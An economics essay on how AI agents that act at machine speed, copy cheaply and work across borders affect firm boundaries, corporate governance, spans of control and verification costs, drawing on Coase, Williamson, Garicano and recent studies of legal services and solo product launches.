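# How AI agents that act at machine speed and across borders change the firm and its governance

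## Why firms exist, how they are governed, and what AI agents change

A firm is an organisation that makes goods or provides services by directing people and equipment itself instead of buying each piece of work on a market. Corporate governance is the set of rules and institutions that a firm's owners use to check the people who run it for them. Economists and lawyers developed their ideas about both for firms staffed by people, who sleep, work in one place at a time and take years to train. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as sending orders, signing contracts or changing files. Much of the older thinking applies to AI agents with little change. The rest depends on facts about people that nobody had much reason to write down, because they were true of every worker.

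### Coase's question and its heirs

In the standard picture of a market economy, prices coordinate what people do. When pay rises in one trade, workers move into it without anyone planning it. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) pointed out that this doesn't describe what happens inside a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. If prices can coordinate work, why do people build organisations in which a boss gives orders?

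Coase found the existing explanations for why firms exist weak. If firms existed because some people like taking orders, those people would accept lower pay to work under a boss, but most people seemed to him to prefer not to have a boss. A liking for giving orders didn't explain firms either, because bosses would then pay for the right to direct others, and they are usually paid to do it. The American economist Frank Knight had traced the firm to uncertainty, arguing that confident people guarantee a wage to cautious ones and direct their work in return. Coase replied that a person with good judgment can sell it as advice, or sign a contract for a result, without directing anybody.

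His own answer was that using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long contracts save some of that work, but the further ahead a buyer commits, the less the buyer knows about what to ask for. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract. An employment contract avoids many of them. The worker agrees once, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details day by day.

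No single giant firm does everything, because organising work inside a firm has a governance cost, the cost of managing, monitoring and motivating people. Coase argued that this cost rises as a firm grows, because managers take on more than they can handle and put people and machines to the wrong uses. These problems get worse when the work is spread over more places, is more varied or faces changing prices. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as making it on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. That point is the firm boundary, the line between what a firm does itself and what it buys from others.

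New technology can move the boundary of the firm in either direction. Coase's example was the telephone, which favours large firms by making distant branches cheaper to manage, but also favours small ones by making outside suppliers cheaper to deal with. The result depends on which cost falls further. The same question applies to AI agents, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suspect that many of the obstacles to firms' growth are specific to humans.

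Oliver Williamson, who built on Coase from the 1970s onward, asked why some transactions cost so much more than others. He emphasised investments that tie partners together. A foundry might, for example, cut an expensive mould for one customer's pump housing. Before it cuts the mould, the foundry can choose among customers and the customer among foundries. Afterwards the mould is worth little to anyone else, so the customer can demand a lower price. The customer is also vulnerable if no other foundry can deliver in time. A foundry that foresees this will want a very detailed contract or will decline to invest, and no contract covers every event. Williamson predicted that the more specialised the investment, the more often one firm will own both stages of production. That firm will have more bureaucracy and weaker incentives, since a salaried manager feels less pressure than an independent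 supplier.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract left open. A takeover transfers that right, though the manager of an acquired foundry can be just as difficult as before. They applied the idea to insurance, where either the insurer or the salesperson may own the list of clients. A salesperson who owns the list has good reason to look for clients who will stay. If the insurer owns it, the insurer can cut the salesperson off from those clients, so the salesperson will put less effort into finding them. Giving one side ownership therefore strengthens its reasons to invest but weakens the other side's, so a merger has costs even when it runs smoothly.

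In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling examined the cost of having others act for you. Their central case is a manager who owns a whole business and then sells 90 percent of it. After the sale, a dollar spent on a grander office costs the manager only ten cents, and the new shareholders bear the other ninety. Jensen and Meckling divided the total loss into what the shareholders spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains despite both. Investors who foresee this offer less for the shares, so the manager has a reason to accept supervision from the start.

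### The company and those who act for it

Most large firms take the legal form of a company, which Americans call a corporation. In law, a company is a person separate from its owners. It owns property, enters contracts and goes to court in its own name, as Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Its owners usually have limited liability, so if the company cannot pay its debts, they lose no more than they put in. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, even if the company owes millions and cannot fully pay its creditors or the people it has injured.

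The owners, or shareholders, elect a board of directors. The board appoints officers, such as a chief executive and a finance chief, who run the business day to day and hire everyone else. Shareholders check the board by voting directors out, by selling their shares and, in some circumstances, by suing on the company's behalf. The board checks the officers through its power to set their pay, dismiss them and approve the largest decisions. Auditors, accountants from outside the company, test its accounts against samples of the underlying records. Courts hear claims that directors or officers acted carelessly or served themselves, and can order them to pay.

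All these checks work at intervals. Shareholders typically vote once a year, and boards meet at most every month or two. Auditors do much of their testing after the year has closed, and a court may not rule until years after the event. People tolerate the gaps partly because an officer can do only a limited amount between checks.

A legal agent is a person or company with authority in law to act for another, called the principal. When a purchasing manager signs an order within her authority, she acts as a legal agent, and her employer owes the money. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, which is the ability to hold rights and duties, from the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own acts. A child has legal personhood but only part of the second capacity, and so can inherit a house but generally cannot sell it. A company has both, while an AI agent has neither under ordinary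 company law. Hadfield and Koh discuss legal personhood for AI agents as something lawmakers could choose to create.

### What an AI agent is and how much it can do

Most current AI agents consist of a large language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system, and writes out its next action. An ordinary program carries out that action and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the goal is met or a limit is reached. The goal can be very general. For example, Hadfield and Koh cite a test proposed by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent gets $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail platform.

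With an AI agent as the worker, Jensen and Meckling's agency problem changes because a supervisor has less reason to worry about idleness and more reason to worry that the agent will work hard at slightly the wrong thing. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people would rather not work, whereas developers can in principle train an AI agent that has no wish to shirk. That would remove one of the main reasons for watching it. But developers cannot write down everything they want from an agent, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every event, so neither the developers nor the principal can be sure what goal the agent has learned to pursue.

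METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI agents can do by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was still growing exponentially. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which credits the news outlet The Information. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs alone. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do,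 according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80 percent success, extrapolations from METR's data overstate the horizon inside OpenAI by a factor of 33. Progress is very fast, but a long horizon on checkable software tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do a manager's job.

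### Three properties that people lack

Suppose a pump maker in Ohio lets an AI agent restock its parts store overnight. The purchasing manager goes home at six in the evening after telling the agent to buy next quarter's parts as cheaply as possible from approved suppliers in Germany, Mexico and Vietnam. The agent starts three copies of itself, one for each country, and each copy places an order about every ten minutes. When the manager returns at eight the next morning, the company has placed 252 orders. If some catalogues list parts by the box of ten and the agent has read each box as a single part, the company has bought ten times as many of those parts as it needs.

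**Speed with continuous work.** Human supervision assumes that a manager can notice a mistake and step in before it does much harm. A clerk who misread the catalogue would have placed only a few orders before a colleague asked about them, and would have stopped for the night. An AI agent can act at machine speed, so fast that consequences build up before a human can respond. Hadfield and Koh recount an early case from financial markets, the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of market value disappeared within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. The Ohio agent is far slower than a trading program but still too fast for its manager. At five minutes an order, reviewing the night's purchases would take her 21 hours, longer than the 14 hours the agent spent buying. This is a verification cost, the cost of finding out whether delegated work was done properly.

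**Cheap copying.** An AI agent's owner can start another copy for the price of the computing it uses, whereas managers usually expect a workforce to grow one hire at a time, with each new person bringing separate judgment. Copies also tend to share their mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh warn that these errors do not average out as different people's errors often do. Suppose 100 human buyers each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a catalogue, independently of one another. On average one of them gets it wrong, and the chance that all of them do is practically nil. If 100 identical copies read the same page in the same way, the average is still one error, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of a hundred. Real copies fall somewhere between these cases, because they see different documents and receive different instructions. An advantage of copying is that one correction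 can reach every copy at once. But shutting down one careless copy does not remove the carelessness, as dismissing a careless human buyer would, because the other copies share it.

**Independence of place.** Employers and governments assume that a worker is in a building that a manager can visit, and in a country whose courts and police can reach the person. Coase counted distance among the things that make a firm costly to run. Distance hardly matters for the Ohio agent. It made contracts in three foreign countries in one night, without a branch office, a translator or a traveller, and the computers it ran on may be in a fourth. A person with a telephone could have done some of this, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. The pump maker still has a warehouse, a bank account and a state of incorporation, and each of its suppliers has an address, but the agent that did the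 buying has no fixed place. Courts can identify people and companies through birth records, identity papers and company registers. Hadfield and Koh point out that nothing comparable yet exists for AI agents, so a supplier in Vietnam with a disputed order can look up the company in Ohio but not the agent.

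## Whether firms shrink or grow when AI agents can contract

The Ohio pump maker's agent placed 252 orders in one night. If buying gets that easy, the company may start to outsource work it now does itself, such as handling warranty claims. But the same kind of agent could make warranty claims cheaper to handle in-house. Most people who write about this start from Coase's comparison of transaction costs with governance costs, but they disagree about which of these costs AI agents will cut more.

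### The case for smaller firms

The argument that firms will shrink goes like this:

1. A firm does a job itself when that costs less than buying it on a market.
2. Much of the cost of using a market is the time people spend on search, bargaining and enforcement.
3. AI agents can do these tasks for far less than people can.
4. The cost of organising work inside a firm doesn't fall by as much.
5. So work moves out to markets, and firms get smaller.

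Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, explain why agents should lower the transaction costs of using markets. A human buyer stops after a few quotes because each one takes time, but an agent can collect and compare many at once, then place the order and follow it up. People also settle negotiations partly because they are impatient, whereas an agent is limited by computing power, so it can run many negotiations in parallel and start them very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. They expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't argue that every shift will be towards the market. Most of their paper concerns agents that shop and search for consumers.

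*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that sell specialised AI software for fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Customers bought a finished package instead of separate parts because connecting the parts, reconciling their data formats and handling errors usually cost more than the vendor's premium. Once an agent can do this work, customers have less reason to pay that premium, except for parts that remain hard for an agent to assemble.

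AI agents may reduce the cost of using markets by less than this suggests, partly because they can cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which AI makes so easy that employers receive large numbers of tailored letters and have to spend more on screening. Similarly, a foundry that gets thousands of automated requests for quotes, few of them serious, might ignore most of them or start charging for replies. Sellers can also make prices harder to compare, and will have more reason to do so when buyers are good at comparing them. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, though many economists had expected it to do so by making search easier.

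Faster search also does not solve Williamson's problem of investments that tie two partners together. An agent might find the pump maker a hundred foundries, but the others are of little use once one foundry has cut the mould.

### The headless firm

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, turn the case for smaller firms into a cost model. They founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for businesses run with AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their headless firm is shaped like an hourglass. At the top, a user describes a goal and software builds whatever screens the task needs. At the bottom, many specialised agents, typically from other companies, compete to do the work. The narrow middle consists of shared protocols (agreed formats for requests and replies) and rules about what each agent may do.

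The model adds up the costs of coordinating all these providers, including integration, which is the cost of building and maintaining connections between them. Without a common standard, every pair of providers may need its own connector, so n providers need up to n(n − 1)/2 of them. That is 45 connectors for 10 providers and 4,950 for 100. With a shared protocol, each provider connects once, so 100 providers need 100 connectors. Integration cost therefore grows with n² without a standard and with n under a shared protocol. The n² rate is a worst case, since few systems connect everything to everything else.

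Verification is harder to bring down. For a task that passes through k providers, Klein and Wieczorek write its cost as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term covers separate checks on each provider's work. Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1 because firms can reuse the same tests for many tasks. The second term covers cross-checks that the providers' results agree, and q is the share of providers whose results have to agree. Both b and d are prices. If γ is 0.5 and q stays the same, growing a task from 4 providers to 16 doubles the cost of the separate checks and multiplies the cost of the cross-checks by 16. A market research report needs few cross-checks because a reader can assess each part by itself. A payment needs many because the order, the ledger and the bank account all have to match. Klein and Wieczorek therefore limit their claim to work that mostly involves reading information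 or that someone can undo, and they exclude core financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems.

A third cost, for audits and policy checks, rises with the number of tasks in either arrangement, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Two testable predictions follow:

- **The cost of adding a provider stays roughly constant.** Connecting the 101st provider should take about as much work as connecting the 11th. Without a shared protocol, it could take ten times as much, because the newcomer may need a connector to each of the 100 already there.
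- **The cost of coordination per task stays roughly level as providers join.** If it rises sharply instead, cross-checks have taken over, and firms have a reason to bring the work back under one roof.

An organisation that runs both older software and agent-based systems could test the first prediction by logging the hours its developers spend on each new connection. Klein and Wieczorek leave such tests to later work and offer anecdotes for now. They report that developers can often connect a new tool quickly through the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for linking AI models to tools, and can swap one search provider for another without changing what users see. They also acknowledge that they assert that γ is below 1 without deriving it.

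Even if both predictions came true, firms might not shrink. A company that owned all 100 components would save just as much from a shared protocol as one that bought from 100 suppliers. In a similar case, as Klein and Wieczorek note, an earlier generation of modular software split programs into separate services without dividing their ownership. So the model needs another reason for the work to leave the firm.

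Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to break up in fields where knowledge quickly goes out of date, such as law, medicine and software. Rules and tools in these fields change so often that a company has to keep rebuilding its in-house systems, while an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. They expect AI to make firms larger in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, where knowledge is more stable. They also expect a few enormous companies to run the narrow middle of the hourglass, and they worry that such a company could use its control over identity, routing or prices to charge everyone else.

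### The case for larger firms

The weakest premise in the argument that firms will shrink is that AI agents reduce the cost of organising work inside a firm by less than the cost of contracting. Hadfield and Koh give reasons to think the cost inside the firm could also fall a great deal. If human limitations stop firms from growing, a firm that replaces people with AI agents may escape many of them. An experienced machinist, for example, can't put everything she knows into words, so a company that opens a second factory has to train people there slowly and imperfectly. A company that uses AI agents can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others.

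Copying also gives large firms an advantage that builds on itself. As agents work, they produce records that the firm can use to train them. Better agents lower the cost of the next unit, so the firm can cut its price and win more work, which produces more records. Hadfield and Koh call this an automation feedback loop. Firms already learn from data on past sales to predict demand, but extra data soon stop improving those forecasts very much, whereas Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to keep improving. If they are right and costs keep falling with output, the industry will tend to concentrate in the firms that produce the most.

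Firms may also spread into more industries, because training in one field may make an agent better at another, and agents may lower the cost of running very different businesses in one company. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split as these costs change. At some point, the economy in the model switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Such a switch would make it hard to predict firm sizes from early data, since they might barely change for years and then change a lot. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm need not have power over prices, and that such power need not harm consumers.

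One weakness in the case for growth is that the firm using an agent may not be the one that benefits from its improvement. If the pump maker rents its purchasing agent, the developer may keep the lessons and sell them to other pump makers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the cost advantage of such a supplier. Suppose 50 companies each need a system that costs $2 million to develop. Building it separately costs $100 million in total. If one supplier builds it for everyone, development costs $40,000 per company, although running costs still rise with use. Economies of scale then make the supplier bigger, while its 50 customers shrink as work moves to the supplier. Whether the average firm grows depends on how the average is calculated.

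Governance costs inside the firm won't fall to zero either, because someone still has to watch for wrong goals and shared mistakes.

### Who stands behind the work

Both sides of this debate focus mostly on the cost of getting work done. But a company also needs someone who can defend the result when a customer, court or regulator challenges it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that this need can keep a job together even when an agent could easily split it up.

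They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user makes a request and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are. AI agents can move the interface boundary easily. For example, a finance manager can ask a general-purpose agent to start an audit, and the agent can call on ten different tools. But the output still isn't an audit, which needs documented evidence and the signature of a professional who answers for it.

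Whether the accountability boundary can move depends on how much it costs to check the output and whether responsibility for it can pass to somebody else. Extracting figures from standard invoices is easy to hand over because a clerk can compare a sample with the originals and the supplier can guarantee accuracy by contract. A legal brief is harder to hand over. Even if its citations are cheap to check, the lawyer who files it remains responsible for it after checking them. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. Hydari and Muzaffar expect a legal software company to offer document comparison as a separate service that any agent can use, while keeping control of the evidence and review behind a final legal opinion.

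Agents can make checking more expensive, because the same request may produce different steps on different runs. A reviewer may need a record of those steps as well as the result. Companies that outsource carelessly can also lose track of their own rules. If someone at the pump maker tells an outside agent to approve all warranty claims under $300 without requiring a photograph, the company has a new claims policy that nobody approved and nobody tests or updates. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated cost of such instructions "rule debt", and they expect it to push some work back to providers that keep proper records.

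In Klein and Wieczorek's account, the marginal cost of an agent's action is the cost of computing plus the expected cost of an error. If an agent uses $2 of computing to sign a contract, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $500. Making the computing free would reduce the $502 total by less than half a percent. Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but the loss from each mistake grows with the value of the contract.

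Accountability doesn't always keep work inside the company that needs it, because sometimes the supplier is the responsible party. A listed company can't sign its own independent audit, so accountability keeps the parts of an audit together inside the audit firm. Klein and Wieczorek expect some medium-sized firms to survive by selling accountability, taking legal responsibility for work that agents have done. Accountability mainly discourages splitting a job among many suppliers, none of whom answers for the whole. It keeps work in-house when the buyer has to answer for it and checking a supplier would be expensive.

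These boundaries can also shift. Insurance, certification and clearer rules make it easier to pass responsibility to a supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of automated investment advice, which spread under the existing rules for investment advisers, with guidance from the staff of the US securities regulator on disclosure and oversight. A serious failure can make responsibility harder to pass on. Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory with illustrations, so how often accountability outweighs cheaper contracting has yet to be measured.

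### A worked example

Suppose the pump maker is deciding whether to assess warranty claims itself or pay a contractor to do it. Doing the work in-house costs $100 per claim, plus $20 for managing it. A contractor charges $90, but finding one, negotiating the agreement and enforcing it add $40 per claim.

| Situation | Inside | Outside | Cheaper option |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Before AI agents | 100 + 20 = $120 | 90 + 40 = $130 | Inside |
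| Agents cut the transaction cost to $10 | 100 + 20 = $120 | 90 + 10 = $100 | Outside |
| Agents also cut the governance cost to $5 | 100 + 5 = $105 | 90 + 10 = $100 | Outside |
| The company must also spend $10 checking the contractor's decisions | 100 + 5 = $105 | 90 + 10 + 10 = $110 | Inside |

Cheaper contracting moves the work to an outside contractor, as Klein and Wieczorek would expect. Cheaper management then narrows the gap from $20 to $5, but contracting still costs less. The work returns in-house only when the pump maker counts the cost of checking the contractor. It has to check because customers will blame it for a wrongly rejected claim, even if the contractor rejected it.

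The last step depends on checking costing more outside the company than inside. If the company also had to spend an extra $10 per claim checking its own agent, the inside cost would be $115 and the contractor would be cheaper again. The work would also stay with the contractor if outside verification cost $4. Small changes in costs that firms rarely record can therefore decide who does the work. Someone who looked only at the first and last rows would see a company that handled its own claims before and after, and might conclude that AI agents had made no difference.

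### Outsourcing and firm size in 2025 and 2026

Legal services provide some of the most detailed recent evidence on outsourcing. Companies can employ their own lawyers or hire law firms, and public data show where lawyers work. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) examine whether AI has moved legal work from law firms into client companies. They work for micro1, which makes benchmarks for legal AI, but their employment figures come from US census surveys.

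Their model shows why it's unclear whether AI will make firms shrink or grow. A company that brings a type of legal work in-house pays a fixed annual cost F, plus a cost c for each job, and avoids the outside price p. This saves money when the company has more than F/(p − c) jobs a year. Suppose an in-house contracts team costs $200,000 a year plus $300 per contract, while a law firm charges $500 per contract. The threshold is then 1,000 contracts a year. If AI halves the fixed cost, the threshold falls to 500. But if AI also lets the law firm cut its price to $400, the threshold goes back to 1,000.

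So far the data look rather like that last case. Among lawyers employed in the US private sector, the share working outside the legal services industry rose from 22.8 percent in 2010 to 28.7 percent in 2019, then only to 29.0 percent in 2024. Zhang and colleagues find no clear acceleration after 2022, and industries that use more AI did not add in-house lawyers faster.

Work seems to be moving between law firms. Revenue at the 100 largest US firms rose 13 percent in 2025, but billable hours in a sample of 50 of them rose 0.1 percent. Medium-sized firms, which charge less, increased their hours by about 5 percent in the second half of the year. Zhang and colleagues think companies may be giving routine work to cheaper firms and leaving the most expensive work with the largest ones. They stress that companies were doing this well before generative AI.

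Individuals have changed their behaviour more. Zhang and colleagues studied federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, in 89 court districts. The share in which at least one party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The increase was largest in several kinds of case that require a long complaint, which fits the idea that people are using AI to draft. Yet the number of cases in which every party had a lawyer also rose, by 21 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Some of the new self-represented litigants might otherwise have dropped the matter rather than hired a lawyer.

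The employment figures stop in 2024, and agents have improved a lot since then. On a benchmark of legal tasks from the AI company Harvey, the best system fully completed about 7 percent of tasks in May 2026 and 25 percent in October. Headcount is also a slow and indirect measure, because in-house lawyers who use AI can take over work from outside firms without new hiring. The legal data are good evidence against a large early shift in lawyers' jobs, but they cover a single industry and don't rule out a shift in the work itself, or one that began in 2026.

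*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people introduce new digital products. Launches rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. The share of solo launches rose most in categories where teams had been common, such as business software and financial technology.

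Kim and colleagues found that much of the growth came from products that were launched once and not updated in the following year. Teams also increased their share of the site's highest-ranked products. AI has made it much easier for one person to start a product, but teams still seem to be better at turning one into a leading product. The study ends in July 2025, and it counts product launches, many of which never became companies.

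Some well-known firms also have high sales and few staff. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) names Midjourney, Cursor and Perplexity, and suggests that generative AI helps small firms most because it replaces staff they couldn't afford. Klein and Wieczorek put Midjourney's revenue at an estimated $200 million with fewer than 40 employees. But some firms served many users with few staff before AI agents existed. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million monthly users when Facebook bought it in 2014.

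Headcount is a poor guide to the boundary of the firm once AI agents do much of the work. Suppose a designer leaves an agency, sets up alone, and has an AI agent do her accounts and write her contracts. Her firm has one person, but it does work she might have bought from an accountant and a lawyer, so by Coase's measure it does more inside than a sole trader's firm used to. If she instead hires specialist agents from ten suppliers, her headcount is the same but much more of the work is done outside. The number of one-person companies could therefore rise whether work was moving into firms or out to markets.

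A better measure would be a firm's payments to other firms as a share of its sales. But this measure becomes ambiguous when a company builds its own software with a rented coding agent, because the company directs the work but buys much of the labour. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) treats such arrangements as hybrids, in which a firm controls some parts of a job and buys others on the market.

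## How hierarchy and supervision change inside the firm

Someone has to supervise the work a firm keeps inside. In the warranty example, the drop in the cost of managing a claim from $20 to $5 was an assumption. Whether AI agents make supervision cheaper depends largely on how many of them one person can supervise. Economists have a simple model of that number, but they built it for human workers.

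### A ladder of problem solvers

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained hierarchy as a way to reduce how much workers must learn. Teaching every worker to solve every problem would be wasteful because many problems are rare. A firm does better to teach its production workers to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to a specialist. At the pump maker, a clerk settles claims for cracked housings alone but asks the claims manager about a pump that a customer ran dry for a month. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

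The span of control is the number of workers or AI agents that one supervisor can handle, and in this model it follows from the supervisor's time. Let each task take a worker one unit of time. A share q of tasks leads to a question, and each question takes h units of the manager's time, whether or not she knows the answer. With n workers, questions take up h × n × q of each unit of her time. She is fully occupied when that product equals 1, so

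n = 1 / (h × q)

Suppose a task takes an hour and answering a question takes half an hour, so h is 0.5. If workers ask about one task in five, q is 0.2 and the manager can handle 10 workers. If they ask about one task in 50, q is 0.02 and she can handle 100. The simplest argument that AI will flatten firms is that agents that rarely need help would let one manager supervise as many workers as ten managers otherwise could.

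The formula assumes that the manager only answers questions. The median US manager spends 40 percent of their time on their own work, according to Gallup (Harter, in *Span of Control*). A manager with 60 percent of her time left for questions could handle 6 workers instead of 10.

### Faster workers, smaller teams

If each agent works 100 times as fast, it finishes an hour's task in 36 seconds. The manager still needs half an hour for a question, but an agent can now finish 50 tasks in that time, so h rises from 0.5 to 50. Even if agents ask about only one task in 50, the span is 1 / (50 × 0.02) = 1, so the extra speed cancels the whole gain from asking less often.

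The manager can support as much work as before. She can answer two questions an hour, which is enough for 100 tasks an hour if one task in 50 raises a question, whether 100 people do those tasks or one fast agent does. A second fast agent adds no output unless questions become rarer. To keep 100 such agents busy, she would need them to ask about only one task in 5,000.

This toy case leaves out several things that help her. One answer can settle the same question for every copy of an agent, as when she explains that a catalogue lists parts by the box. She can use AI to prepare her answers, which lowers h. Other agents can take the questions first and pass on only the hardest. An idle agent also costs little, so it may not matter to the firm if most of its agents are waiting for her.

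Other omissions make a manager's job harder. Real questions come in bunches, so a manager who is fully booked on average will have a long queue. Some decisions may also need a person however good the agents become. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models this as a minimum share of a manager's time, f, for each subordinate. The number of people she can supervise can then rise towards 1/f but never past it, so a minimum of 2 percent would cap her at 50. The paper assumes this minimum and does not measure it.

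### Answers that someone has to check

In Garicano's model, workers know when they are stuck. The Ohio purchasing agent that read boxes of ten as single parts did not know it was making a mistake, so it would have asked no questions and its q would have looked excellent. A span of control based only on how often workers ask questions is too high if they make mistakes without noticing.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add the time that people spend on checking. In one version of their model, AI answers workers' questions in place of human experts, and the firm requires a person to validate all work that the AI has guided. In slightly simplified notation, the span becomes

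n = 1 / [(1 − r) × h + (r − x) × (v + e × h)]

Workers can solve a share x of problems alone, and the AI can handle problems up to difficulty r. Problems too hard for the AI go to an expert. Each of the AI's answers takes time v to check, and a share e of them are wrong and still need an expert's time.

The manager with 10 workers, who solve 80 percent of problems alone, could supervise 100 workers if an AI raised the share solved without her to 98 percent and nobody checked its answers. If one AI answer in ten is wrong, and checking an answer takes her a fifth as long as answering the question herself, she can supervise about 27. If checking takes as long as answering, she can supervise about 9, fewer than without the AI. The time spent checking can therefore determine whether a firm gets flatter, even when the AI is right nine times out of ten.

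### Who moves up and who moves down

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's model and let jobs, teams and wages adjust across an economy. All the AI agents have the same knowledge, and the outcome depends on how much they know compared with people. Basic AI knows as much as people who did routine work before AI. It takes over some of that work and moves the most knowledgeable human workers up into problem solving. Advanced AI knows as much as people who solved the harder problems before AI, and it moves the least knowledgeable of them down into routine work. The model can therefore produce firms that replace junior workers with AI as well as firms that replace managers.

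AI does not always widen spans of control. In Ide and Talamàs's model, advanced AI gives everyone who remains a problem solver a larger team. Basic AI gives the most knowledgeable solvers smaller teams, because they switch from helping the best human workers to helping AI agents that know less and need help more often. In the examples they plot, h, the solver time each request for help takes, is 0.5. At that value, a solver could support between three and four AI agents that can each solve 42.5 percent of problems, or about 13 that can each solve 85 percent.

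Basic AI harms the least knowledgeable people by competing with them for routine work and drawing the best experts away from helping them. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. If AI can only give advice and cannot do the work itself, the least knowledgeable gain the most, but total output is lower.

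The model's assumptions favor AI in some respects. Ide and Talamàs assume that employers can see exactly how much everyone knows, and that an agent that fails to solve a problem produces nothing. In practice, an agent that places a wrong order costs the pump maker money. They also measure computing in units of human time, so a very fast agent in effect counts as many agents, and the model leaves out the speed problem.

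Firms in the model never use AI agents at two levels of the same hierarchy, because all the agents know the same things and an AI supervisor would get stuck wherever an AI worker did. This is a reason to doubt that agents could supervise one another, but it depends on ranking all knowledge on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption and lets two problem solvers know different kinds of things. One can then solve some problems that the other cannot, and together they can solve problems that neither could alone. The same mathematics applies to two different AI models, so a firm may gain from having one developer's agent supervise another's.

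### When a layer of management becomes redundant

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, leave out the questions that workers pass up and compare costs instead. Their rule is that moving a task from a person to an AI agent saves money exactly when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C is the person's cost, and R is the person's risk of errors and other failures. C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the AI agent, and λ converts risk into money. Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract for $60 with an expected loss of $10, and an AI agent does it for $5 with an expected loss of $80. The agent's total is $85 and the lawyer's is $70, so the work stays with the lawyer.

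Under the rule alone, a firm simply chooses whatever is cheaper once it has counted every cost. The model's predictions come from assumptions about how those costs change. Banerjee and colleagues assume that extra capability costs no more for AI than extra skill does for people, that the training cost per use of an AI system approaches zero as firms use it more widely, and that management costs rise no faster with the number of layers for AI managers than for human ones. For humans, they rise steeply. In a firm with D layers of management, the person at the top costs (1 + r₀D)^D times as much as a line worker. If r₀ is 0.1, that is about 2.2 times as much with three layers and 7.6 times with five.

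They then prove that the cheapest number of management layers with AI is no greater than the cheapest number without it. But the proof needs another condition, which they call layer redundancy: a firm with AI that has more layers than the human optimum can always remove one without raising its costs. They acknowledge that this condition does not follow from their cost assumptions, yet the result follows almost directly from it. Suppose four layers are cheapest for a firm without AI. If a firm with AI can always remove a layer without raising its costs when it has more than four, then four layers must be at least as cheap for it as five or six. To show that the firm becomes strictly flatter, they also have to assume that going from four layers to three saves money. The theorem can help a firm decide what to measure, but it gives little reason to expect a particular firm to flatten.

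A flatter firm with the same number of line workers needs wider spans of control, meaning more direct reports per manager. With 1,000 line workers and three layers of management, the average span (geometric mean) is 10. With two layers, it is about 32. If agents are fast and their work needs checking, managers may not have time to supervise that many.

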